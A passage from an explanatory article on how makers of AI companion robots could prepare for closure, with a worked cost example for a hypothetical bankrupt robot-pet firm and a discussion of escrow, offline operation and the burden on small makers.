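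None of these designs has been tested on users, and some could backfire. A lonely man might take a cheerful suggestion to move on as rejection, or he might have no friend to write to. The researchers acknowledge that human company may not be available to everyone. An adult who is content with a companion might reasonably resent an app that decides when she has outgrown it. The farewell is easier to justify when the service really is closing.

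Two of the proposals also conflict. The researchers want clear endings, but they also want users to be able to export their records, and some of the people stuck in a cycle of repairs were using such records. An export could comfort one user and keep another trying to revive a companion for months. Since no one can know in advance which will happen, it seems better to let people have their records and decide what to do with them, though a company should not promise that a file will bring a companion back.

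### A firm with 10,000 robots runs out of money

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has sold 10,000 robot pets at $800 each. The robots rely on the company's servers for recognition, memory and most of their behaviour, and the servers cost $5 per robot per month, or $50,000 a month in total. This example shows which duties could survive if the company ran out of money.

| Rule | What it requires | Cost if prepared early | If left until bankruptcy |
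|---|---|---|---|
| Three months' notice | Servers stay on after the announcement | $150,000 | Fails, as nobody pays for the servers |
| Offline operation | Tested software for walking, touch and charging without a connection | $400,000 | Fails, as the engineers have gone |
| Spare parts | A stock of motors and batteries, with repair instructions | $200,000 | Mostly fails, as creditors can claim the stock |
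| Released software | Server code and instructions held by an outside body | $100,000 | Uncertain, as creditors may want to sell the code |
| Portable history | A download that owners can use at any time | $50,000 | Fails when the servers go off |
| Planned farewell | A last routine in the robot and guidance for families | $50,000 | Partly works, as a letter is cheap but new software is not |

Preparing all six would cost $950,000, or $95 per robot. Buyers would pay most of that through a price about 12% higher in this case. Owners would also have some later costs, such as running the released software or paying a repairer.

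Two rules that are more generous to customers would fail. Refunding everyone would cost $8 million, and keeping the servers on would cost $600,000 a year indefinitely. A law can order a bankrupt company to do either, but customers would generally have to share whatever was left with the other unsecured creditors.

When the duty takes effect therefore matters more than how generous it is. Yang and colleagues suggest regulators could require insurance, money held in escrow or a written transition plan before a robot goes on sale. Escrow means an outside party holds the money or code and releases it when an agreed event occurs. In this example, the company would pay $15 into a protected fund for each robot it sold, enough for three months of servers. If the company kept the money in its ordinary bank account, it would probably spend it trying to survive, or creditors would take it.

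Robots should be sold with software that works offline, so that nobody has to send an update during a crisis. A regulator could test this by disconnecting the robot and seeing what it still does.

A buyer might also rescue the service, as happened with Moxie. The law could require the buyer to keep the original company's promises, but each promise would lower the price the buyer would pay and might drive away the only bidder. A fund and an offline mode avoid that problem because the original company has already paid for them.

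These duties would burden small makers most. In this example, offline software, code held in escrow, a download tool and a farewell cost $600,000 no matter how many robots the company sells. For a company with 500 customers, that is $1,200 per robot, more than the robot's price. Regulators could exempt the smallest firms, but those may be the most likely to fail. It would be better to waive most of the duties for any robot that works fully without a server, as the early Aibo did with its memory card.
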